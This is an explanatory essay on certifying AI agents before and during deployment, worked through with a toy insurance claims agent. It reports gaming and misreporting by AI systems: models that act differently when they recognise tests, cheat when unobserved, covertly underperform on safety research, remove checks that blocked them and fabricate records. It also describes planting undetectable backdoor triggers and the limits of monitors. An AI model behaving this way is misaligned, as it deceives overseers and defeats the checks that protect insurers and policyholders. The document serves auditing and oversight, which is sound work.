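Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* puts the number of cars at roughly 482,000, sold from 2008 onwards. Each car needed an EPA certificate of conformity, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

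The laboratory measurements behind those certificates were accurate, and repeating them would not have exposed the software. Even if the cars had passed 30,000 laboratory runs, the zero-failure bound would have applied only to laboratory runs. Regulators uncovered the software only after independent researchers had measured cars' exhaust on the road. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed to look for such "defeat devices" (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015).

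Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, but an AI system can learn to do this from its training data without its vendor knowing.

### Two models with identical test results

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general version of the problem, which they call the separation theorem. A toy claims agent shows how it works. Let $c$ be +1 if the policy covers the damage and −1 if it does not. Let $r$ be +1 if the receipts match the amount claimed and −1 if they do not. Let $v$ be 1 if the invoice carries a particular reference code and 0 otherwise. An honest agent and a compromised one calculate the scores

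$$s_{\text{honest}} = c + r - 1 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{compromised}} = c + r - 1 + 8v$$

and each pays when its score is above zero.

| Claim | Honest agent | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, receipts match, no code | 1: pays | 1: pays |
| Covered, receipts do not match, no code | −1: refuses | −1: refuses |
| Not covered, receipts match, no code | −1: refuses | −1: refuses |
| Not covered, receipts match, code present | −1: refuses | 7: pays |

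If no test claim contains the code, the last term is zero throughout the test and the two agents give every claim the same score. Their accuracy, confidence and any other statistic an assessor could calculate from the results are therefore also the same. Suppose that after release 10% of claims carry the code, and that the insurer owes nothing on half of those. The compromised agent would then wrongly pay 5% of all claims, which is 500 times the certified limit.

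The theorem applies to any quantity that depends only on the test inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs. For any accuracy gap below 50 percentage points, there are two models that match on every such quantity during certification but differ in accuracy by at least that gap in use. They also differ in what Shakhovska and colleagues call explanation fidelity, which measures how closely the influence of each feature on the score matches a trusted reference. The honest agent's sensitivities are (1, 1, 0) and the compromised agent's are (1, 1, 8). The experiments measure fidelity as the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which gives the compromised agent 0.17. A certificate would require at least 0.80.

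Shakhovska and colleagues checked the result on an artificial problem with twelve features and the same planted weight of 8. The two models gave identical outputs in the test. Once the missing feature appeared, one model was right 82% of the time and the other 41%.

If certifiers see only outputs, a statistical test that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents will also flag only 5% of compromised ones, however many claims the certifiers run. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifiers who can reach a model only through a vendor's interface cannot certify it against this kind of failure before release. They suggest audits on the vendor's premises, weights held in escrow, secure hardware, or access agreements with outside evaluators.

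A second theorem covers features that are rare in the test data rather than absent. If the feature's variance there is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the difference between the two models on any output statistic shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ does, but the difference in their sensitivities remains. For a rare yes-or-no feature like the reference code, the variance is roughly the share of claims that contain it. If that share is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 claims has a 26% chance of including the code. An assessor would need about 300,000 claims to be 95% sure of seeing it once, and about 600,000 to be equally sure of seeing a wrong payment.

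### How much the theorem proves

The proof takes only a few lines, because a model's outputs on claims without the code carry no information about its outputs on claims with it. It shows that such pairs of models exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues explicitly do not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature, so a certifier cannot use the theorem to estimate the risk from any particular product.

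The corollary also assumes that the assessor tests only the kinds of input in the certification data. But an assessor can invent invoices with odd reference codes, and a single claim with the right code would distinguish the toy agents without any access to their weights. Red-teamers work this way, but they fail when the trigger is too specific to guess. A code of twelve random letters and digits has about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 150,000 years.

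The explanation check has a different weakness because it needs a trusted reference. A reviewer can spot the weight of 8 as unusual by comparing the agent with one known to be honest, or by already knowing that reference codes should not matter. An insurer that buys a finished agent has no honest version to compare it with, and a language model has no short list of features to read.

Even with a reference, the check performed worse in experiments than one might expect from the theorem. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which messages from Telegram war channels people would forward widely, and planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the widely forwarded training examples. Adding the cue to other messages then fooled the classifier 88% of the time, compared with 28% before the planting. The classifier's coverage, or how often its set of plausible answers includes the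 right one, stayed at the 90% target. The change in its sensitivities, measured as 1 minus the cosine, rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger. But the certificate's limit is 0.20, so a classifier that the cue fooled 88% of the time would still have passed.

With a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the check completely missed the attack. The researchers planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of one class of training examples, and it then worked 99% of the time. They calculated the model's sensitivities on ordinary texts without the phrase, so the phrase barely showed up in the results. Access to a model's internals is little help in detecting a trigger if the auditor runs the model only on inputs that don't contain it.

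### Backdoors that survive inspection

A malicious developer can make detection harder still by planting a backdoor, which is a response to a secret trigger like the reference code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide a backdoor with digital signatures, which let software confirm who issued a message. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a practical amount of time.

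The developer of the claims agent could add a component that checks whether the last characters of an invoice are a valid signature on the rest. The agent would pay any invoice that passes this check and handle all others normally. An assessor who can only submit claims would have to forge a signature to find a claim that the agent treats differently. The same method works for any machine-learning model.

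An auditor who can read the model might notice the extra component. For one family of training methods, however, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient check can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" for cases where one party trains a model for another.

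The stronger result covers only classifiers trained by particular methods, not the language model in a claims agent, and it requires a developer who intends to deceive. But it shows that auditors can't rely on access to the weights alone. To guard against this attack, the auditor would have to supply the random numbers and confirm that the vendor used them. Certification would then cover how the vendor made the model as well as the finished product.

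### Evaluation awareness

Language models can behave differently when tested even if nobody has planted a trigger. Tests often contain signs that they are tests, such as made-up data, tools that give inconsistent answers, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models get better at spotting such signs as they become more capable, so a test that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness".

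The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study from the MATS research programme and Apollo Research. The researchers asked models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests. Leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did almost as well as people, although they suspected tests too often. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

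Developers' own reports show the same trend. To look for evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigator review transcripts of automated audits, using tools that read the model's internal activity. An AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also finds more signs of awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

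cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is the figure a certifier needs. If awareness made the model more careful in 43% of audits, the results are too favourable, and if it made the model careless, they are too harsh.

### Better or worse under test?

One independent experiment found that a model cheated much less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task in which cheating was easy, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on the rest of peralice's benchmark, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary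 programming task that nobody had set up as a trap. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison uses a single task.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

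The models' reasoning also suggests why they did worse. When it described the purpose of the test correctly, the models followed the warning 61.3% of the time. When it described the purpose as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would make ignoring the warning the right response, they followed the warning only 22.8% of the time. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in use, so the test was still useful for ranking them even though its percentages were wrong.

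Training can produce the same pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a Claude model on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack, but it agreed when the prompt said that a grader would score the answer and the grader was visible in its environment.

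A model's performance can also depend on what it is told its work is for. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports an OpenAI experiment in which the model met about 16% of hidden requirements when the instructions presented a coding task as work on AI capabilities, and about 10% when they presented a matched task as safety research. OpenAI first noticed the problem in real sessions, and in most of them the model's reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams, who worked on the study, thinks the model may find such tasks dubious but not openly refuse them. Whatever the reason, a certifier who relies on the model to help with a safety assessment would get worse work without being told.

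The error in a certificate can be large. Suppose the claims agent makes no mistakes on test claims that it recognises and errs at its usual rate on the others. Only the unrecognised claims are then evidence about real use. If the agent recognises a share $a$ of $n$ claims, the effective sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-a)$$

If $a$ is 84%, roughly the highest rate in OpenAI's test, 30,000 clean claims count as only 4,800, which rules out error rates above about 1 in 1,600 rather than 1 in 10,000. An assessor could compensate with more claims if $a$ were known, but the system's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on it, because a system can recognize a test without writing that it has. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized".

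### Who seems to be asking

Models respond to who the user is as well as to signs of a test. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The team gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people at the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally shows the model the user's email address, so the team put each identity there and in a short memory file. In four sets of about 100 items each, Claude predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers and handled borderline requests.

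Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known people in AI than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. Differences between individuals were much larger than these averages. Confidence dropped by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from her, but 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

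Zhong and colleagues then compared how 24 models from six families answered Askell and ordinary users. Her name lowered stated confidence in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3% of cases, yet their answers still shifted. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence fell nearly as much with reasoning switched off. An auditor who reads only a model's reasoning would therefore miss most of the effect.

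These are small effects on what models say about themselves, and nobody has shown that they change the outcome of an important task. The team also scaled up only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, and dropped several that had not. Even so, the study gives assessors a reason to hide the source of their test claims. An assessor who submits 30,000 claims from a certification company's email addresses is measuring how the agent treats certification companies rather than policyholders. The test claims should arrive through the insurer's usual web form, with the names, addresses and spelling of ordinary policyholders.

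### Realistic tests and access to internals

Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point, while another model simulates the tools. This removes many signs of a test but not all, because the simulated tools sometimes give inconsistent results. As a shortcut, testers often insert text into a model's earlier turns and see whether it continues in the same spirit, but models can sometimes detect this too. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified inserted text that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms.

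An assessor with access to a model's internals can directly measure how awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Researchers compare the model's internal activity in test-like and ordinary situations to find the pattern that distinguishes them. They then suppress that pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing random patterns had much less effect. With the pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 showed misaligned behaviour more often than Claude Opus 4.5 ordinarily does, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

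This result is more useful to a certifier than a count of suspicious transcripts because it shows the direction of the error and its rough size. It is still incomplete, since other patterns may carry the same information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give this kind of access to four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each needs, the access covers model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as well as OpenAI's researchers. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers access to researchers the most important. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier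 AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can get no more done than one with no access.

The claims agent's vendor probably rents the language model from a developer and has never had the weights, so it cannot give them to the assessor. The assessor would need an agreement with the developer or a report from an evaluator who has one. Without either, the certificate can cover error rates on representative claims and the attacks that the testers tried, but the assessor should state in it that nobody has checked the model for hidden triggers or measured its evaluation awareness.

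### The dispute over sampling real use

Chiodo argues that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that checking random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

The Volkswagen case supports both of them. Road measurements revealed what laboratory tests could not, but only after hundreds of thousands of the cars had been sold. Such a delay matters more when the harm can't be undone. The insurer can hold back a random sample of live settlements until adjusters have checked them, so a wrong payment in the sample costs nothing. But the sample would not reveal the secret reference code until a fraudster had started using it.

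Searching for failures before release addresses Steinhardt's objection more directly. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data. But these searches take place in test environments, which the model may recognise, so the results also need to be compared with how the model behaves in real use.

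The insurer can start by comparing common decisions, such as refusals, because differences in them show up in much smaller samples than rare errors do, and no adjuster has to settle a claim again. Suppose the agent refuses 12% of 5,000 test claims and 15% of 5,000 live claims of the same kinds. The gap of 3 percentage points is more than four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The assessor should not apply the error rate from the test to live claims until somebody has explained the difference. Equal refusal rates, however, would not rule out a dormant code.

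## How can a system be certified while it is in use?

In-deployment certification means keeping, narrowing or withdrawing a certificate based on evidence gathered while the system is in use. This evidence can show whether the system behaves differently under test, and when a certificate that was true on the day of issue has stopped being true. In-deployment certification works only if somebody notices a problem soon enough and the finding changes what the system may do.

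### Why certificates go out of date

The claims agent's certificate lapses on any change to release 3.2, but somebody has to decide what counts as a change. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, proposed a list to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists changes such as new model versions, model providers, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, approval thresholds and customer groups. If an employee of the insurer raises the agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €10,000 by editing a setting, the agent is then working outside its certified operating conditions, although the vendor has changed nothing.

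Assessment is slow compared with software development. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about version 26.2 of a product that controls what AI agents may do. The product's maker said the process took under six months. A vendor that updates its product every month could release several new versions during such an assessment.

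Performance can also decline when nobody changes the system. Shakhovska and colleagues trained their classifier of Telegram war messages on data from January 2026, then left it unchanged. Its error rate rose from 13% in January to 35% in May as the news changed. War news moves unusually fast, so this decline is likely worse than typical.

The claims agent could decline in the same way. Say it gets 1 in 20,000 ordinary claims wrong, but 1 in 200 of those with a handwritten invoice. Handwritten invoices normally come with 0.5% of claims, and the overall error rate is about 0.75 in 10,000, which is within the limit. Then a large storm brings in many small builders, and the share rises to 20%:

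$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{200} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The error rate is now ten times the certified limit, although the software has not changed. Attackers also keep learning, so the claim about resistance to attack becomes less reliable even in a year without incidents.

### What a quarterly retest misses

At the certified limit, the agent makes 30 wrong payments a quarter. At 1 in 1,000 it makes 300. If an assessor retests 1,000 random claims every quarter, the chance of seeing at least one error after the tenfold rise is

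$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Up to 300 wrong payments can accumulate before the next retest, which has a 37% chance of finding no errors and leaving the agent in use for another quarter. If the error rate rises at a random point in the quarter, the agent makes an average of about 325 wrong payments before a retest finds an error.

One error is weak evidence that an agent exceeds its limit, because an agent exactly at the limit also makes at least one error in about 10% of these retests. The assessor therefore needs a follow-up sample of 3,000 claims, which takes adjusters 750 hours to check. In a sample of that size, an agent with an error rate ten times the limit makes two or more errors 80% of the time, compared with 4% for an agent at the limit.

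Continuous review does little to shorten the delay unless adjusters also check more claims. If they spread the same 1,000 checks evenly over the quarter, they check one claim in 300, and an average of 300 wrong payments go out before they catch one. Without continuous review, the average is 325. If they check 1,000 claims a month, which takes 250 hours, they catch the first wrong payment after an average of 100, or one month.

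### Who notices a wrong payment

These figures assume that an adjuster who looks at a wrong payment recognises it. If adjusters recognise only half, the averages double to 200 wrong payments and two months. The insurer can estimate this share by slipping known errors into the review queue. If adjusters catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably recognise between 67% and 89% of errors of that kind, though real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

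Policyholders are the other source of warnings, and the insurer does not have to pay them. Suppose they and the staff report 10% of all wrong payments. An agent at its limit would then lead to an average of one report a month. The insurer could set an alarm at four reports in a month, which such an agent would set off by chance in about one month in fifty. After the tenfold rise, there would be an average of ten reports a month. If the rise began at the start of a month, the fourth report would come on average after 12 days and 40 wrong payments, far sooner than the retest would detect the rise.

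But if people report only 1% of wrong payments, the insurer gets about one report a month even after the rise. An alarm set at two would then go off in only one month in four, and the quarterly retest is the better detector. The share of errors that people report also depends on the type of error. A claimant whose valid claim the agent refuses has a reason to complain, while one who receives €300 too much usually does not. An insurer that relies on complaints will therefore miss overpayments, which only random review can find.

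Sampling is a poor way to catch a single harmful action. Suppose the claims agent can also send email, and it emails a claimant's bank details to the wrong builder just once. Every payment is correct, and nobody finds the message for two months, during which the insurer could have warned the claimant.

A reviewer who read a random 1% of the agent's sessions would have had a 1% chance of seeing that email. For an action that happens once and may be hard to undo, the operator needs software that checks every action against a list of permitted ones, or a block that stops that kind of action altogether.

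### Warnings that need no correct answers

Adjusters take 15 minutes to check whether a settlement was right, but some warning signs can be spotted without that check. On a normal day about 17 of the agent's 3,300 claims include a handwritten invoice, and after the storm about 670 do. Anyone counting them would see the change within a day, before policyholders had time to complain. But somebody has to know beforehand that handwritten invoices matter.

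A more general method is to train a small classifier to tell this month's inputs from those in the certification sample. If it does no better than guessing, it has detected no change, but if it separates them easily, the inputs have shifted, whatever the reason. Shakhovska and colleagues combine this signal with two others, changes in the features the model relies on and its uncertainty about new inputs. The combined signal is meant to show when the model has left its "competence envelope", their term for the range of conditions in which its answers and reasons both stay dependable.

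Their main result is a rank correlation of 0.90 between the monitor's readings and the true error rate on Reddit posts about climate change. A value of 1 would mean that the monitor ranked the periods in exactly the right order by error rate. On the Telegram messages, the correlation was 0.60. Each figure is calculated from five points, one per year or month. Five points in random order would reach 0.90 or more about one time in 24, and 0.60 or more about one time in six.

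A simpler reason for caution is that the error rate rose in every period in both datasets, so ranking the periods by date would have scored a perfect 1. The monitor did no better than that. Its reading for Telegram fell slightly between March and May, while the error rate rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. The monitor estimates the error in each period from that period's inputs. It does not predict errors years ahead, although the paper's introduction suggests it does. It is still useful because it gives an estimate without waiting for the correct answers.

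A system can also use the monitor to decide when to abstain. When the Reddit classifier answered only the half of the cases that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 32.4% to 23.4%, a reduction of 28%. The same proportional reduction would lower the claims agent's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400, which is still seven times its limit, and adjusters would have to settle the other half of the claims, 50,000 a month. All these tests used simple classifiers of short texts, so it is still unknown whether the method works for an agent that reads documents and takes actions.

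Another of the group's experiments may be more useful to a designer. They built systems that combine two kinds of input, such as the text of a post and data about its author, and then corrupted one of them. Giving more weight to whichever part was more confident did no better than a plain average, because the part with corrupted input was still confident. Giving less weight to inputs that had drifted further cut the error rate on Reddit from 45% to 31% when the text was corrupted, but raised it slightly, from 22.7% to 25.4%, when the inputs were clean. For the claims agent, this is a reason not to use the model's own confidence as the main alarm.

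### Changing what the agent may do

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, draws a distinction between monitoring, which reports how a system behaves, and assurance, which decides whether it may stay in use. Many organisations have dashboards and no rule for what happens when a line on one of them turns red. In-deployment certification needs that rule in writing before the first alarm, while nobody yet has a reason to argue about it. For the claims agent it could look like this, again with invented details:

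| Status | What puts the agent there | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | All indicators within their limits | Settle and pay every claim within its operating conditions |
| Due for reassessment | One error in the month's random sample, or four confirmed reports in a month | Continue, while adjusters check 3,000 further claims |
| Restricted | Handwritten invoices in more than 1% of a day's claims | Pay other claims; adjusters settle those with handwritten invoices |
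| Suspended | Two or more errors in the 3,000 claims, or a failed recovery drill | Propose settlements, which adjusters approve |
| Withdrawn | No correction within 30 days | Nothing |

The 1% threshold follows from the error rates. When 1% of claims include handwritten invoices, the overall error rate is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, so any higher share pushes it over the limit. On a normal day the share stays well below 1%, so false alarms should be rare.

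Narrowing the permitted use is usually better than suspending the agent, because it still handles ordinary claims well. AIUC likewise prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the institution can demonstrate which parts of the system a change leaves unaffected. This is hard to demonstrate for a language model, since a new prompt meant to improve how it reads invoices can alter how it reads everything else.

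Restricting a system also creates more work for staff. After the storm, 20,000 claims a month come with handwritten invoices, and adjusters need 5,000 hours to process them. An insurer without 30 spare adjusters will want to lift the restriction quickly, so the rule for lifting it has to withstand that pressure. Shakhovska and colleagues would readmit a system only when it again meets every condition of its certificate.

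While the restriction is in place and adjusters settle the handwritten claims, the corrected agent can be tested on the same claims in the background, without paying any of them. To keep the overall error rate at 1 in 10,000 when a fifth of claims are handwritten, the agent may get at most 3 in 10,000 of those wrong. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 10,000 handwritten claims without an error. That many arrive in two weeks, and the adjusters are settling them anyway. If the vendor fixed the fault by replacing the model, however, the agent is a new release, and the ordinary claims need a fresh sample as well.

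### Recovery drills

An insurer can measure recovery time directly, whereas error rates have to be inferred from samples. In its submission, AIUC suggests that institutions record how long they take to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile an agent's mistakes. They can measure most of these times in a drill.

In one possible drill, the insurer runs a copy of the live system that makes no real payments. It installs a faulty release 3.3 that gets 1 claim in 100 wrong, and doesn't tell the staff on call. At 139 claims an hour, the drill might go as follows:

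| Stage | Time taken | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 20 hours | About 28 wrong payments |
| Contain it by switching to the backup model | 1 hour | About 1 more |
| Roll back to release 3.2 | 3 hours | The system works at 60% of normal speed |
| Restore full speed | 12 hours | Speed climbs steadily from 60% to 100% |

The certificate allows up to 400 percentage-point-hours of lost performance, and the incident passes with a total of 381. The slow period after containment accounted for 360 of these, 120 in its first stage and 240 in its second. The 21 hours before containment added only 21, because the agent was still settling 99% of claims correctly. Yet all 29 wrong payments, nearly the full allowance for a quarter, were made in those 21 hours. Ten more hours without detection would add only 10 percentage-point-hours to the measured loss, but another 14 wrong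 payments. If a certifier reports only the total, the report will barely reflect the most harmful part of the incident.

The drill also shows that the certificate's 15-hour limit for full recovery is ambiguous. The staff completed recovery 15 hours after they contained the fault, but 36 hours after it began. Vendors will prefer to count from containment, so the certificate has to specify when the 15 hours begin.

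The time it takes to reverse the damage has to be measured separately. The insurer can reopen a wrongly refused claim within minutes of learning about the mistake, but it may never recover money it wrongly paid to someone who has already spent it.

Twelve monthly drills without a failed recovery rule out only failure rates above about 22%. Recovery times provide more information than a pass or a fail. If conditions stay similar, there is a one in thirteen chance, or about 8%, that the next recovery will take longer than any of the first twelve. This estimate applies to the kinds of fault the insurer has rehearsed, and drills held at ten on a Tuesday morning provide little evidence about recovery from a failure at three on a Sunday.

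Some conditions for recovery are outside the insurer's control. The insurer can roll back only if the old version still exists, and a developer that rents out its models may have retired the model used in release 3.2. The insurer must also be able to stop the agent. Biometric Update reports that guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026 called for the ability to halt agents immediately and for tamper-proof logs of what they do. AIUC adds that institutions should test whether such an intervention works, and the containment stage of a drill tests this.

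### AIUC-1

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has been on the market since 2025 and is the closest thing to in-deployment certification for AI agents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to individual agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the procedure as seen by Schellman, the first accredited auditor. The client and the assessors decide which agents to cover. AIUC then looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. Next it attacks the agent in production, testing for invented facts, hidden instructions, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Most organisations need four to eight weeks. Sensiba (2026), another auditing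 firm, says that auditors review the production code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC's tests include thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November 2026, after AIUC watched it audit the customer-service company Cresta.

Logs are strong evidence for some requirements. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence includes the list of tools the agent may use, its transaction limits, a record of every call it made, and an independent test in which somebody tries to make it exceed its authority. An auditor with a complete log can check by computer whether any of the claims agent's 300,000 settlements in a quarter exceeded €5,000. Because the check covers every settlement, it has no sampling error. The assessor can't tell from the log whether the policy entitled a claimant to the money,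 and still needs adjusters to review a random sample.

AIUC advises institutions to rely on these records of actions rather than on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. This is sensible because models often recognise a test or a user without writing it down. An insurer can also keep the records even if the model's developer hides the reasoning.

The quarterly tests are the weaker part, at least for keeping the certificate accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies, describes the AIUC-1 mark as a sign that the agent has been independently validated through quarterly attacks. But Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask the vendor for the latest retest. An agent could therefore do badly in a March retest while customers still see a certificate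 from the previous November. Publishing each retest next to the certificate would solve most of this problem.

Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. An insurer should check that the certified agent is the one it is buying. AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which creates obvious conflicts of interest.

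For recovery, the standard requires written plans. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists plans for privacy breaches and for harmful outputs, each with a responsible person and steps for notification and repair. These plans are necessary, but they don't show how long recovery would take, so the claims agent's certifier would have to add the drills.

### Approving changes in advance

Quarterly tests are of little use to a vendor that wants to update its product before the next test. For medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will validate each one, and the risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer may release updates that follow the plan without applying again. A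 change outside the plan can require a new application.

The claims agent's vendor could ask its certifier for something similar. The plan might permit a newer model from the same developer if that model settles 30,000 fresh claims without an error and passes a drill. The plan would not permit a higher payment limit or a new type of insurance. Such a plan replaces the rule that every change voids the certificate, which vendors can evade by calling a change too small to count.

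Under such a plan, the vendor should test each version against the certified limit rather than against the previous version. If each monthly update may be up to 10% worse than the one before, every update can pass and the error rate can still triple within a year, since 1.1 multiplied by itself twelve times is 3.1. Even with a fixed limit, the chance that a bad version passes by luck grows with the number of updates, as it does when a vendor repeats a failed test, so live monitoring is also needed to catch such versions. If a version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and all twelve versions in a year are at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 46%.

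UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, links monitoring to the argument that the product is safe. The developer writes a safety case, a structured set of claims with the evidence for each, and attaches measurable thresholds called safety performance indicators. A reading beyond the threshold means that a claim is false or its evidence inadequate, even if nobody has been harmed. For example, a developer might claim that payment software never pays twice. If the software sends a second payment and the bank happens to block it, the insurer loses nothing and a count of losses stays at zero. The claim is still false, and the developer has to find out why before the bank fails to block another duplicate. Developers can learn from near misses this way, but only when they involve a claim written in the safety case.

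### Earning wider permission

The designs discussed so far begin with a full certificate and take parts of it away. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr, David Danks and Ufuk Topcu, 2023) instead proposes certifying a few pairs of a use and a context at first, then revising the permitted set as testing and experience produce evidence. The claims agent might begin with claims of up to €1,000 in ordinary weather and only later handle claims of up to €5,000 or work during storms. Early mistakes would then involve small sums. But evidence from the easy cases may not apply to harder ones, as the handwritten invoices show, so each new pair needs its own sample. With many pairs, the samples become very small.

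Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe a scheme for certifying robots while they are in use. Each permission covers one robot doing one type of task at one site. It starts as provisional, becomes earned after supervised work, and can be suspended or revoked. A robot that misses its targets automatically loses its earned status and one level of autonomy. A minor injury or near miss suspends the permission, and a serious injury revokes it. The scheme also limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. A robot whose software changes only through approved updates can reach a higher level than one that learns on site, because learning on site changes the robot after it has been assessed.

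The automatic demotion is the best idea in the proposal. The payment software would lower the claims agent's limit as soon as an indicator crossed its threshold, and a manager would have to justify raising the limit again. An automatic rule can misfire, but a few hours of unnecessary caution do much less harm than a month of wrong payments.

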